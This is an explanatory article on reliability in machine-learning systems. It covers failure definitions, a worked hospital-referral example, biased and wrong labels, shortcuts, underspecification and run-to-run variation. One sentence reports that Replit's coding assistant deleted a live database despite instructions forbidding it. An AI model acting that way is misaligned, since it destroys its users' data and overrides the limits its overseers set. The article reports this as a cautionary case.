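# Unreliability in machine-learning systems: where errors come from, what human checking changes, and how sudden and gradual failures differ

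## What counts as a failure in a machine-learning system

Machine learning builds software from examples. Developers collect instances of a task together with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs come close to those answers. Systems built this way now help to diagnose patients, steer cars, answer customers and write program code, so it matters to many people how often they go wrong and when. Engineers who work on valves, pumps and electronics study such questions in reliability engineering, and much of its vocabulary also applies to machine learning. The word "failure" is harder to apply, because learned systems usually lack the written rule for the right answer that makes failures easy to recognise in other software.

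### Learned systems and programmed ones

In the *Introduction* to *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) compares two functions. One computes a taxpayer's deductions from income and expenses, and its documentation cites the part of the US tax code that determines the result. A tester who gets an odd number can check the law and show that the function has a bug. The other function transcribes the speech in an audio file. Its documentation can state little more than that purpose, because nobody knows how to write rules for which sound waves correspond to which words, which is why developers use machine learning for the task.

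To build the transcriber they choose a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (parameters), and fit it to recordings for which they already have transcripts. With inputs x₁ … xₙ and right answers y₁ … yₙ, training searches for parameter values θ that make the average loss

(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where L is a number that grows as the model's output f_θ(xᵢ) moves away from the right answer yᵢ. The quantity is an average over one collection of examples. A low value leaves room for any particular output to be badly wrong, and it offers no guarantee about inputs unlike those in the collection.

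A fitted model's output depends on its type. A classifier assigns an input to one of several fixed categories. A spam filter, for example, returns a score such as 0.93 for "spam", and the surrounding software moves the message if the score passes a threshold that someone chose. A language model, such as one used to draft e-mail replies, computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, draws one, appends it and repeats, so the same request can produce different replies. An agent uses a language model to take actions through software tools over several steps. An airline's agent might look up a booking, check the fare rules and issue a refund. Agents can do damage that text alone cannot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

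In software testing, a test oracle is whatever distinguishes a right result from a wrong one. For a function that calculates tax deductions, the oracle is the tax code. According to Seca (2021) in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, the data serve as the oracle for a learned model, but they do not always represent the problem correctly. A model can therefore misbehave even when its training code has no bugs. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) observes that one unexpected output does not necessarily indicate a bug either, because developers validate these models by aggregate scores.

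Testers have tried to make up for the missing oracle. They can run several systems on the same input and treat disagreement as a warning, but *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that separate implementations can share the same errors. More recently, they have asked one language model to judge the output of another. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) sorts such checks by the source of their authority, because a check that encodes a written specification may have the same syntax as one that encodes only a model's guess. A few problems allow a strong oracle. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026), a program analyses a formal description of an environment to find the correct answer for every state, and the testers compare a language model's replies with those answers. This method requires a formal description,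 which telephone calls and hospital letters don't have.

One can overstate the contrast. Kästner rightly notes that complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components. Even so, there is already a basis for settling a dispute over the deduction function, whereas settling one over a transcript requires somebody to decide what the transcript is for and how good it must be for that use.

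### Failure, error and fault

Such a decision is a requirement, and reliability engineers define failure as not meeting it. Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, gives the example of a shutdown valve that is required to close within 15 seconds. If it takes 16 seconds, it has failed, even though it does close. If the owner relaxed the limit to 20 seconds, the same closing time would not be a failure. Whether the closing time increased over years or overnight makes no difference to whether the valve has failed, though it matters a good deal for predicting the failure. Del Frate (2012), in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, also reads the engineering standards as defining failure as crossing a limit of acceptability, after which an item can still perform its function, though unsatisfactorily.

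An error is a difference between an output and the correct output. It is a failure only if the requirement does not allow it. In Rausand's example, a pump must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. If it was designed to deliver 105 and delivers 108, it has an error of three litres a minute but has not failed. Similarly, most customers will accept a transcript that changes "gonna" to "going to", but changing the name of a disease would probably violate any requirement a doctor would agree to.

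There is some dispute about who sets the requirement. Del Frate discusses Chillarege's proposal that software fails when a customer's expectation is not met or no useful work is done. Yellman replied that engineers will call a product a failure when it demonstrably performs below specification, whatever its customers think. This reply is especially relevant to language models, because their false answers often read as well as their true ones. If a model gives a customer a fluent but wrong account of the refund rules, it has failed even if the customer is satisfied.

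"Fault" is the most awkward of these words because engineering standards use it in two senses. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) uses it for the failed state, so the valve, which fails when its closing time passes 15 seconds, has a fault from then until somebody repairs it. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), the entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state". Del Frate reports that the software glossary of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, uses the word for a defect in a device or an incorrect step in a program. A fault in the IEC's sense typically follows the failure, while a fault in the IEEE's sense comes before the failure and may cause it.

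The second sense of "fault", extended to include data, suits learned systems better. A fault is then a flaw in data, model, software or hardware that can cause errors. The older IEC definition of failure, the "termination" of an ability, suggests an item that once worked, but a model trained without examples of a certain disease never gained the ability to recognise it. This fits Rausand's category of systematic fault, which design or installation introduces without any earlier failure. It is clearer, though, to call the gap in the examples the fault, present from the start, and each later misreading of a patient's letter a failure that occurs at a particular time.

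Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Electropedia's *reliability* entry for the numerical measure writes this as R(t₁, t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the interval. According to the companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), the interval can also be measured in operating cycles or distance instead of clock time, if the units are clear. For learned systems, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests counting calls to the algorithm, or miles for a self-driving car. The exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures.

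### The three parts of a reliability claim

Two concerns from the 2021 paper, failure and environment, return in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), co-written by one of the same statisticians. Pan, Hong and Xie hold that a claim of reliability means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (which they call the "operational envelope") and evidence. The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and environment that the claim covers.

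In an invented example, a hospital receives letters from general practitioners referring patients to specialists. A classifier sorts each letter into an urgent, soon or routine queue. The hospital wants to claim that at most 1 in 200 urgent letters ends up in the routine queue.

| Part of the claim | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | The model puts a letter in the routine queue that two consultants, reading it independently, would mark urgent; a third consultant settles disagreements. A letter that reaches no queue within an hour is also a failure. |
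| Operating conditions | Typed letters in English about adult patients, from the 40 general practices in the area, on the current referral form, with the current version of the model. Handwritten letters, children and emergencies lie outside the claim. |
| Evidence | 9,000 letters from the past year that the developers kept out of training, of which the consultants marked 600 urgent. After launch, consultants re-read a random sample each week. |

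Because the consultants' judgement takes the place of a missing rule, the definition has to provide for their disagreements. It also doesn't count some errors as failures. A routine letter in the urgent queue wastes a clinic appointment, but the hospital accepts this unless such letters keep patients who need the appointments from getting them. The hospital also has to decide how to count letters that the model declines to sort. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. Under that rule alone, a model that handed back every letter would never fail, so the hospital would have to cap the share it can hand back.

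For systems that write out their reasoning, Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer that follows an invalid argument as a failure of reasoning. If failure is relative to a requirement, this holds only when the system's owner requires sound reasoning. An owner may have good reason to require it, since a correct answer reached by luck is weak evidence that the next answer will be correct. But Pan and colleagues also warn that a fluent written chain of thought can be an after-the-fact explanation rather than a record of how the model reached its answer.

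How much the hospital can claim depends on the number of urgent letters tested. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 200, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 urgent letters would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result on all 600 is therefore just enough, at the conventional 95% level, to support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 200. With 400 urgent letters, the chance would be 13%, which is too high. The 8,400 less urgent letters in the collection don't help support the claim, because the failure the hospital cares about can only happen to an urgent letter.

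Pan and colleagues also write that such evidence holds only while the conditions stay materially unchanged, and that a new model, prompt, tool or workflow calls for a retest of whatever it affects. If the hospital redesigns its referral form, last year's 600 letters are no longer enough evidence. Hong and colleagues include the training data in the operating environment, so an object absent from that data counts as outside the intended conditions. Taken literally, this would let a developer excuse almost any failure afterwards by finding that the input was unfamiliar. Conditions that a clerk can check in advance, such as the patient's age or the version of the form, are harder to abuse.

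### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of test cases a model gets right, which counts every error equally regardless of severity. Two referral models that each sort 97% of the 9,000 letters correctly make 270 errors each. All of the first model's errors put routine letters in the soon queue. The second model sends 90 urgent letters, 15% of all the urgent ones, to the routine queue, and its other 180 errors are harmless. Under the hospital's definition, the first model has no sorting failures and the second has 90.

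The per-letter failure rate also doesn't specify a period of time. If failures occur independently with probability p per urgent letter, the probability of handling n urgent letters without a failure is R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ. At 50 urgent letters a month, a model that exactly meets the 1-in-200 target has a 78% chance of a month without a failure and about a 5% chance of a year without one. A manager who hears only the per-letter rate may be surprised that a year without a failure is so unlikely.

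Field records often contradict the assumption that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode, in California from December 2017 to November 2019. For two of the four companies, monthly counts varied about as much as they would if the events were independent. They varied twice that much for Waymo and three times that much for Pony AI. In the hospital, a practice that changes its letter template could produce a dozen failures in a week. Such clustering makes a year without failures more likely than the formula suggests, but it also makes bad weeks much worse.

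The car data also show why a count of failures should be compared with exposure, in this case the distance driven. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles against Waymo's 0.083. Even this rate is a limited measure of danger, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car can behave hazardously without anyone taking over.

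An average success rate also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. If one agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and never the tenth, and another has a 90% chance of completing each task, both average 90%. But over five attempts at each task, the first succeeds every time on 90% of tasks and the second on 59%. Users of the first agent can also learn which tasks to do themselves. Pan and colleagues accordingly call mean task success the least informative form of evidence.

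Rabanser and colleagues measured how far accuracy and reliability differ in practice. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced tool faults and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but the combined reliability score rose only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one supporting program for each, are a narrow basis for judging agents in general. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

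Their score also differs from reliability in the engineering sense because it deliberately excludes capability. An agent that fails a task on every attempt gets the top score for consistency on that task, even though its probability of performing the intended function is zero. Rabanser and colleagues present the measures as a working tool, not as a new definition of reliability. Read that way, the results show that newer agents succeed more often without becoming much steadier, so a buyer needs both the success rate and the score. How much steadiness matters depends on the use. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be good enough where a person approves each output but unacceptable where nobody does.

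### Where errors come from

Errors can come from training examples that are biased, incomplete or wrongly labelled, because the model reproduces what they contain. Kästner describes an imaginary transcription start-up with a customer who finds the transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular barely intelligible. Having too few such speakers in the training recordings would be enough to cause this. The referral model could make similar errors if consultants had underrated the complaints of some group of patients in the past.

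Glitches are faults in the software, data pipeline or hardware around a model, as opposed to flaws in what the model learned. At Kästner's start-up, audio files sit in a processing queue for days, and a botched model update causes a major outage. Other glitches are harder to notice. If the hospital's scanning software dropped the second page of every letter, the classifier would still return scores based on the first page.

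Some errors remain even with good data and sound software, because the outputs are only probable. If a classifier's scores are accurate, about one in five of the letters it scores 0.8 for "urgent" will not be urgent. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, and likely text can be false. Pan and colleagues recount that a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court, both apparently produced by AI.

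These sources can combine, as in a hypothetical case described by Pan and colleagues. A maintenance assistant searches a store of manuals and retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong action. The outdated manual is a fault in the data. If the search software should have filtered it out by date, there is also a glitch, and the model's confident wording is a probable continuation of the text it received. Someone who tested each component alone might find nothing broken, since the search returned a relevant document and the model summarised it faithfully. The failure is visible only if the requirement covers the whole system, including what the technician does to the machine.

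## Checking training data for bias, gaps and wrong labels

Developers usually divide one collection of examples into a part for training and a part for testing. The test part shows how the model does on cases it has not seen, but it has the same faults as the rest of the collection. If the collection leaves out a group of patients, or if many of its labels (the answers recorded as correct) are wrong, a model can reproduce the fault and still score well. People checking the system therefore have to examine the examples themselves and also find evidence from outside the collection.

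### Groups with too few examples

Training makes an average loss small, and a small group has little weight in an average. If group g makes up a share w_g of the examples and the model's average loss on it is L_g, the total is

Σ w_g L_g.

If a group makes up 2% of the training examples, lowering its average loss by one unit lowers the overall average by only 0.02, about the same as lowering everyone else's average loss by 0.02 units. A group with no examples has no weight in the loss, so nothing in training pushes the model towards the right answers for it. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of language software that understands a speaker from New York City but not the same sentence from someone in Appalachia.

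The same weights conceal the problem in the test score. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the cases from a group that makes up nine tenths of the test set, and on 60% of the cases from the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915,

or 91.5%, which looks respectable. A second model that gets 96.5% on the large group and 50% on the small one scores slightly higher, at 91.9%. A developer who chooses by overall accuracy will pick the second model, although it is no better than a coin toss for one person in ten if the task has two equally common answers.

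The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each group, but this takes more cases than people tend to expect. To estimate an accuracy a to within a margin d at the usual 95% confidence level, one needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

cases drawn at random from the group. With a = 0.60 and d = 0.05, n is 369. A tester who has no idea of the accuracy beforehand should plan for 385, the figure for a = 0.50, where the uncertainty is greatest. If the group makes up a tenth of the test set, a random sample would have to contain about 3,700 cases to include enough of them. It is cheaper to collect extra cases from the small group on purpose and give them their true weight of 10% when computing the overall figure. With only 60 cases from the group, the margin is about 12 points either way, so a measured 60% could mean anything from 48% to 72%.

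Checking for rare failures takes even more data. For example, the hypothetical hospital would need about 600 urgent letters from patients whose relatives translated and wrote down their words to make its 1-in-200 claim for that group separately. That is as many as it needed for all patients together.

Models sometimes learn better from unequal shares of each class. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment by Lian and others that varied the shares of three classes, from a third each to 98% of one class and 1% of each of the others. They trained two kinds of model on two sets of data about pairs of genes, with 28 combinations in all, each run twice, and measured how well the models ranked members of a class above non-members. On test sets with equal shares, balanced training data generally gave better results. On one of the two data sets, however, both kinds of model did best when the third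 class made up more than a third of the training data, perhaps because that class was harder to learn. The experiment concerned classes rather than groups of people, but the weights work in the same way.

### Labels that record something else

A dataset can cover every group and still have labels that record the wrong quantity. This happens when developers want to predict something that nobody has measured, such as how ill a patient is, and instead train the model on something available in existing records. The label is then a proxy for the real target.

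The best-known case concerns the commercial risk scores that American health systems use to help choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with evidence of the patients' actual health. Signs of uncontrolled illness showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The product predicted the cost of future care. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them at the same level of illness, and the model correctly predicted this lower spending. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

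Even a perfect prediction of cost can understate how sick one group is. Suppose, for simplicity, that cost is proportional to illness, but the health system spends 20% less on one group for the same illness. A member of that group then has to be 25% sicker than someone outside it to have the same predicted cost, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.

The obvious checks would not have found the fault either. Obermeyer and colleagues note that cost looks like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, which returned to the problem with another set of claims data, models in the original study predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Checking accuracy by group would therefore have missed the fault, because it would have compared the predictions with the faulty label. *Representational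 Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional test of validity as a reliable measure. That is true if the test covers only whether cost is well recorded and predictable. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by a fairly ordinary method, comparing the label with a second measure of health separately for each group.

Such a comparison can be made with little data. The later work on claims data drew a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and labelled them by total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It then used AEquity, a measure of how readily a model learns each subgroup's labels, to choose the least biased label, and reports that the small sample was enough to do this.

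It is less certain how widely the original result applies. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that it rests on one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The full article reporting the result, reprinted in a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, cites industry estimates that tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The size of the disparity in those other tools can't be inferred from one product, but the same mechanism will operate wherever the gap between the label and the target differs between groups.

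Deleting the column that records race does not close the gap, because the costs remain lower and other columns reflect the same history. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole model that ignores ethnic origin but counts previous offences, a number that can reflect biased policing. Deleting the column also makes the model harder to check later, because checkers can't compare results between racial groups without a record of race.

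### Labels that are wrong

A simpler fault is a wrong label, such as "cheetah" on a photograph of a tiger. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every example by hand would have cost too much, so they first obtained predicted probabilities for each example from a model that had not trained on it. From the pattern of disagreements between the predictions and the labels, they estimated how many labels of each class were wrong. They then flagged that number of examples, choosing those where the recorded label had the lowest probability compared with the most likely alternative.

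Five paid workers looked at each flagged example. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, the researchers counted that label as an error. In two large sets, the workers saw only a random sample of the flagged examples. On average across the ten sets, they confirmed 51% of the flags, so the model's flags alone would have been unreliable. The confirmed errors averaged 3.3% of labels, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In ImageNet, the standard set of photographs for comparing image classifiers, the researchers counted 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, nearly 6%. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples that the model did not flag.

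A 3% error rate in the labels is far too high for testing a strict requirement. Suppose 18 of the hospital's 600 letters labelled "urgent" were really routine. A perfect model would send those 18 to the routine queue and appear to fail on 3% of urgent letters, six times the permitted rate. This is why, under the hospital's definition of failure, two consultants read each letter independently.

Since 2021 attention has moved to language models, and audits of their test questions have found error rates at least as high. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took questions from 15 older benchmarks. Developers had stopped reporting scores on these benchmarks because models got 90% to 95% right and people blamed the rest on bad questions. The researchers gave each question to several models and checked it by hand if at least one model's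 answer differed from the recorded one. Of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. One problem gave the number of bags as 14, then asked how many bags there were, with 2 as the recorded answer.

After this cleaning, the average number of errors per model on SVAMP fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so about three quarters of the apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark. On a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Most of those errors were real, and anyone who blamed bad labels for the last few per cent of wrong answers would have overlooked them. Vendrow and colleagues tested models available in January 2025, so the models' scores are now out of date, but the wrong labels remain until someone corrects them.

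Newer and harder tests also contain errors. FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

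In programming tests, the "label" is often a set of automatic checks that the model's code must pass, so it is a proxy as well. In SWE-Bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, as a replacement for an older benchmark that was also faulty. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete change could pass.

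By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed 80.3% of them must have passed some broken ones. The benchmark's faults had therefore made some models look better as well as worse. The faults date from the benchmark's construction, when its makers took tests that programmers had written for one change and used them to judge every possible solution. Developers had reported scores on it for months before the audit appeared.

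OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and it funded FrontierMath, so outsiders have reason to repeat such audits. The method is also biased, because reviewers who check only the questions models get "wrong" find the errors that lower scores and miss the ones that raise them. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a bad question if every model agreed with its official answer. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found.

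### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn to predict them from a feature that will be missing in use. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Winkler and others of a model that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The model relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions that they already thought were cancerous. Ink was good evidence of cancer in those photographs, but in a clinic where the model helps to make the diagnosis, nobody has drawn it yet.

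A similar problem could arise with X-rays. Suppose two hospitals contribute images to a collection, and one treats much sicker patients. A model can lower its training loss by recognising which hospital took the image, from a metal marker or the tone of the picture, and raising its estimate of disease for images from the hospital with sicker patients. It will still score highly on test images from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, the same clue will be unrelated to disease or related to it in the opposite way.

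Some shortcuts that models learn look like medical facts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with stroke but show that a patient sees doctors often, so a model that uses them will tend to do worse for patients who rarely do.

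A tester who suspects a shortcut can change the suspected feature and leave everything else alone, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. The hospital could replace the letterhead on 200 referral letters with that of another practice and count how many letters change queue. If the letterhead should make no difference, each letter that changes queue is evidence of a fault. The test can't detect shortcuts based on features that nobody thought to change.

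Hidden subgroups are also hard to check, because the records have no column for them. The class "urgent" in the hospital's data includes common conditions, such as suspected cancers, and rare ones, such as pressure on the spinal cord. Suppose five of the 600 urgent letters concern the rare condition and the model sends all five to the "soon" queue. It can still be right on more than 99% of urgent letters. Accuracy might also look similar across ages, sexes and practices, since the five patients could come from any of these groups. Only a clinician who reads the errors one by one is likely to notice what they have in common.

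Vendrow and colleagues found subgroups of this kind in language models by reading the models' written reasoning on the questions they got wrong. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only five errors on 274 cleaned school mathematics problems. One problem of this type asks how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils need. The model correctly computed 737 and then rounded up to 738, explaining that there can't be a fraction of a bus. The researchers generated more division problems and found that the mistake was more common when the answer had few divisors. When the answer was a prime number, the model made the mistake 20% of the time. Vendrow and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Problems about pupils and buses often leave a remainder, which may lead the model to round up, but this would not explain the effect of prime numbers.

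The researchers found another pattern in questions that ask which of two events happened second. Three models named the first event in over 85% of the generated examples, while other models had no trouble. In each case the researchers noticed one odd error, guessed what kind of question caused it and wrote enough questions of that kind to measure the error rate. This is a practical way to find a hidden subgroup, though it depends on somebody first noticing an error.

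### Equal scores, different models

Training data can favour the wrong solution, as with the ink on the skin lesions, but often they merely fail to rule it out. If every tumour in the collection has both an irregular outline and an unusual colour, a model can use either and get the same score, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one it uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on test data from the same source. Similarly, many pairs of numbers satisfy the equation x + y = 10, and nothing in the equation favours one pair over another.

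The model a developer gets may depend on details that nobody regards as a decision, such as the random values from which training usually starts. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet and changed only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The 50 models had almost identical accuracy on the usual test images, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two of the models, taken at random, disagreed on 16% of the usual test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

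The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. The versions performed similarly on the kinds of camera in the training data but differed more on a kind that was not in it. The comparison used 287 images from the new camera, and a difference in spread that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Ten versions of a skin-disease model varied more in performance within some skin types than overall. The extra variation seemed to be systematic for one type, but for another it was no more than chance would produce in a group of 437 cases. D'Amour and colleagues rightly describe the skin results as exploratory.

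Gaps in the data make the problem worse for the missing groups. In a further experiment, the researchers built many predictors of a trait from people's genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that tend to occur together. A predictor's performance for British people was only very weakly related to its performance for others (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups). Some predictors did work acceptably for others, but the training process had no way to select them.

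Retraining with several random seeds can help tell underspecification from a shortcut that works on the training data. If all the versions fail in the same way at the new site, the examples probably favour the wrong feature, and the developers need different examples. If only some versions fail, the examples don't determine which feature the model learns. The developers can then test for the behaviour they want and choose a version that shows it. Whenever the hospital retrains its classifier, it has to repeat the tests by group and by site, even if the letters and the overall accuracy haven't changed.

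The image and medical models in these experiments date from 2020. Vendrow and colleagues found that some language models fail on one kind of question while others do not. This is consistent with underspecification, but it is weaker evidence because those models came from different companies and had different training data.

### Five checks, in order

The hospital should begin by checking the data's provenance: where the examples came from, who labelled them and for what purpose. This takes little effort and can show early on that the project should stop. At this stage the hospital should also ask, as the bias checklist does, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. If the labels record the queue in which each letter was eventually placed, they also reflect how full the clinics were that week. Checking provenance will not reveal mistakes that nobody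 wrote down. A hospital that buys a finished language model may learn little about its training text and will have to rely more on the later checks.

The hospital then checks coverage by counting examples by practice, age group, condition and version of the referral form, and comparing the counts with the letters it expects to receive. It should count urgent letters separately in each group, since a practice with 300 letters may have supplied only four urgent ones. The counts can show which groups in the table have few or no examples, but not which groups the table leaves out. They also can't show whether the labels are correct, even in groups with many examples.

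For the label audit, the consultants should re-read two sets of letters without seeing the old labels. The first should be a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The second should be letters where a model's prediction differs from the label. This set turns up more errors per hour of reading, but it can't give the error rate because it leaves out letters where the prediction and the label are both wrong in the same way. Re-reading also misses mistakes that all the readers share. If the consultants have always underrated chest pain in women, a second consultant will confirm the first one's label.

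The hospital should compute results by group only after checking the labels, because accuracy measured against bad labels means little. It should give the number of cases and the margin of error beside each figure. If it compares 20 groups at the 95% level, it should expect about one apparent difference by chance even when the model treats them all alike, so it should test any surprising result on new cases before acting on it. The check misses hidden subgroups and can pass a model whose labels are biased, as in the health-care costs example.

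The last check is to test the model at a new site, using letters from a hospital that supplied no training data and labels from that hospital's own consultants. This is the best chance to expose a shortcut or an underspecified model, because the clues specific to the first site are gone. The original hospital should run this test even if it never plans to use the model elsewhere, because its own practices will one day change their forms and staff. But a test at only one new site will miss any fault that both sites share. If both health systems spend less on the same group, for example, cost will look like a sound label in each. The test also covers only the data available at the time, and after deployment inputs can change or a broken data feed can corrupt them.

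### More data and larger models

Many engineers answer these worries by saying that the model just needs more examples or more parameters. More examples do reduce the errors that come from chance. In a simple case, the typical error of an estimate from n examples is about

√(b² + s²/n),

where s measures the random variation between examples and b is the bias of the source. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and b stays where it was. A risk score trained on the bills of every patient in the country would predict costs extremely well and would still underrate the needs of patients on whom the system spends less.

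Collecting more data is a better remedy for missing cases. If a car's software fails to recognise a road sign behind a branch, photographs of signs behind branches should help. Cummings doesn't deny this, but she questions how practical it is, because every new sensor and every new set of conditions needs another large collection. She made this argument in 2021, along with a broader claim that machine learning cannot reason from context to fill in what it does not see. That claim concerned the image recognition of the time, but her point about the effort of collecting data does not depend on it. The point applies most strongly to rare situations, where each further example takes longer to find.

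The evidence on larger models seems to conflict. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet as a whole, but on the mislabelled examples, larger models agreed more often with the wrong labels and less often with the corrected ones. If the share of mislabelled test examples rose by 6%, a small network would outperform a larger one on the corrected labels. Vendrow and colleagues found the opposite tendency in language models. The more capable models made fewer errors on the cleaned questions, and average error rates ranged from 0.75% for the best model to 11% for the worst.

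These results are compatible. A larger model can learn finer patterns in its examples, including systematic mistakes that occur in both training and test labels. The same ability improves its answers where the labels are right. Northcutt and colleagues isolated the examples with wrong labels, while Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected them before testing. Even after those corrections, more capable models did not always make fewer errors. On one set of 164 reading questions, o3-mini, which did very well at mathematics, made 35 errors, while the generally weaker GPT-4o mini made 16.

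Using a larger network and more training images did not remove underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments either. They compared ResNet-50 with a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. On pictures with very low contrast, the larger network scored 46% against ResNet-50's 9%. But its scores also varied more between versions, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8, although the comparison isn't exact because the researchers varied the two networks' starting values in different ways. Someone who buys a larger model can reasonably expect a better average score but still needs to test the version they receive.

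The usefulness of additional data depends on where they come from. If a group sends a tenth of the letters, 4,000 more letters in the usual mixture will include about 400 from that group. The hospital could instead ask for 400 letters from that group directly, and the consultants would then label 400 letters instead of 4,000.

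## Measuring how much answers vary from run to run

A fitted classifier normally returns the same score for the same letter. Suppose the hospital replaces its classifier with a language model that reads each letter and writes the name of a queue. The same letter could then go to the urgent queue on one reading and the soon queue on the next. Testing each of the 600 urgent letters once would not show how often this happens. The hospital would have to submit each letter several times and measure the model's consistency, the degree to which it gives the same result each time.

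### Sampling and temperature

Engineers call a language model's random draw of the next token (a word or part of one) sampling. The model gives each possible token a score zᵢ, and the usual formula for the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the temperature T is a setting that controls how widely the probability spreads. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "urgent" a probability of 60%, "soon" 30% and "routine" 10%. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they are 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. A lower temperature makes the model's first choice more regular without making it more correct. If this letter belongs in the soon queue, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a right answer from 30% to 20%.

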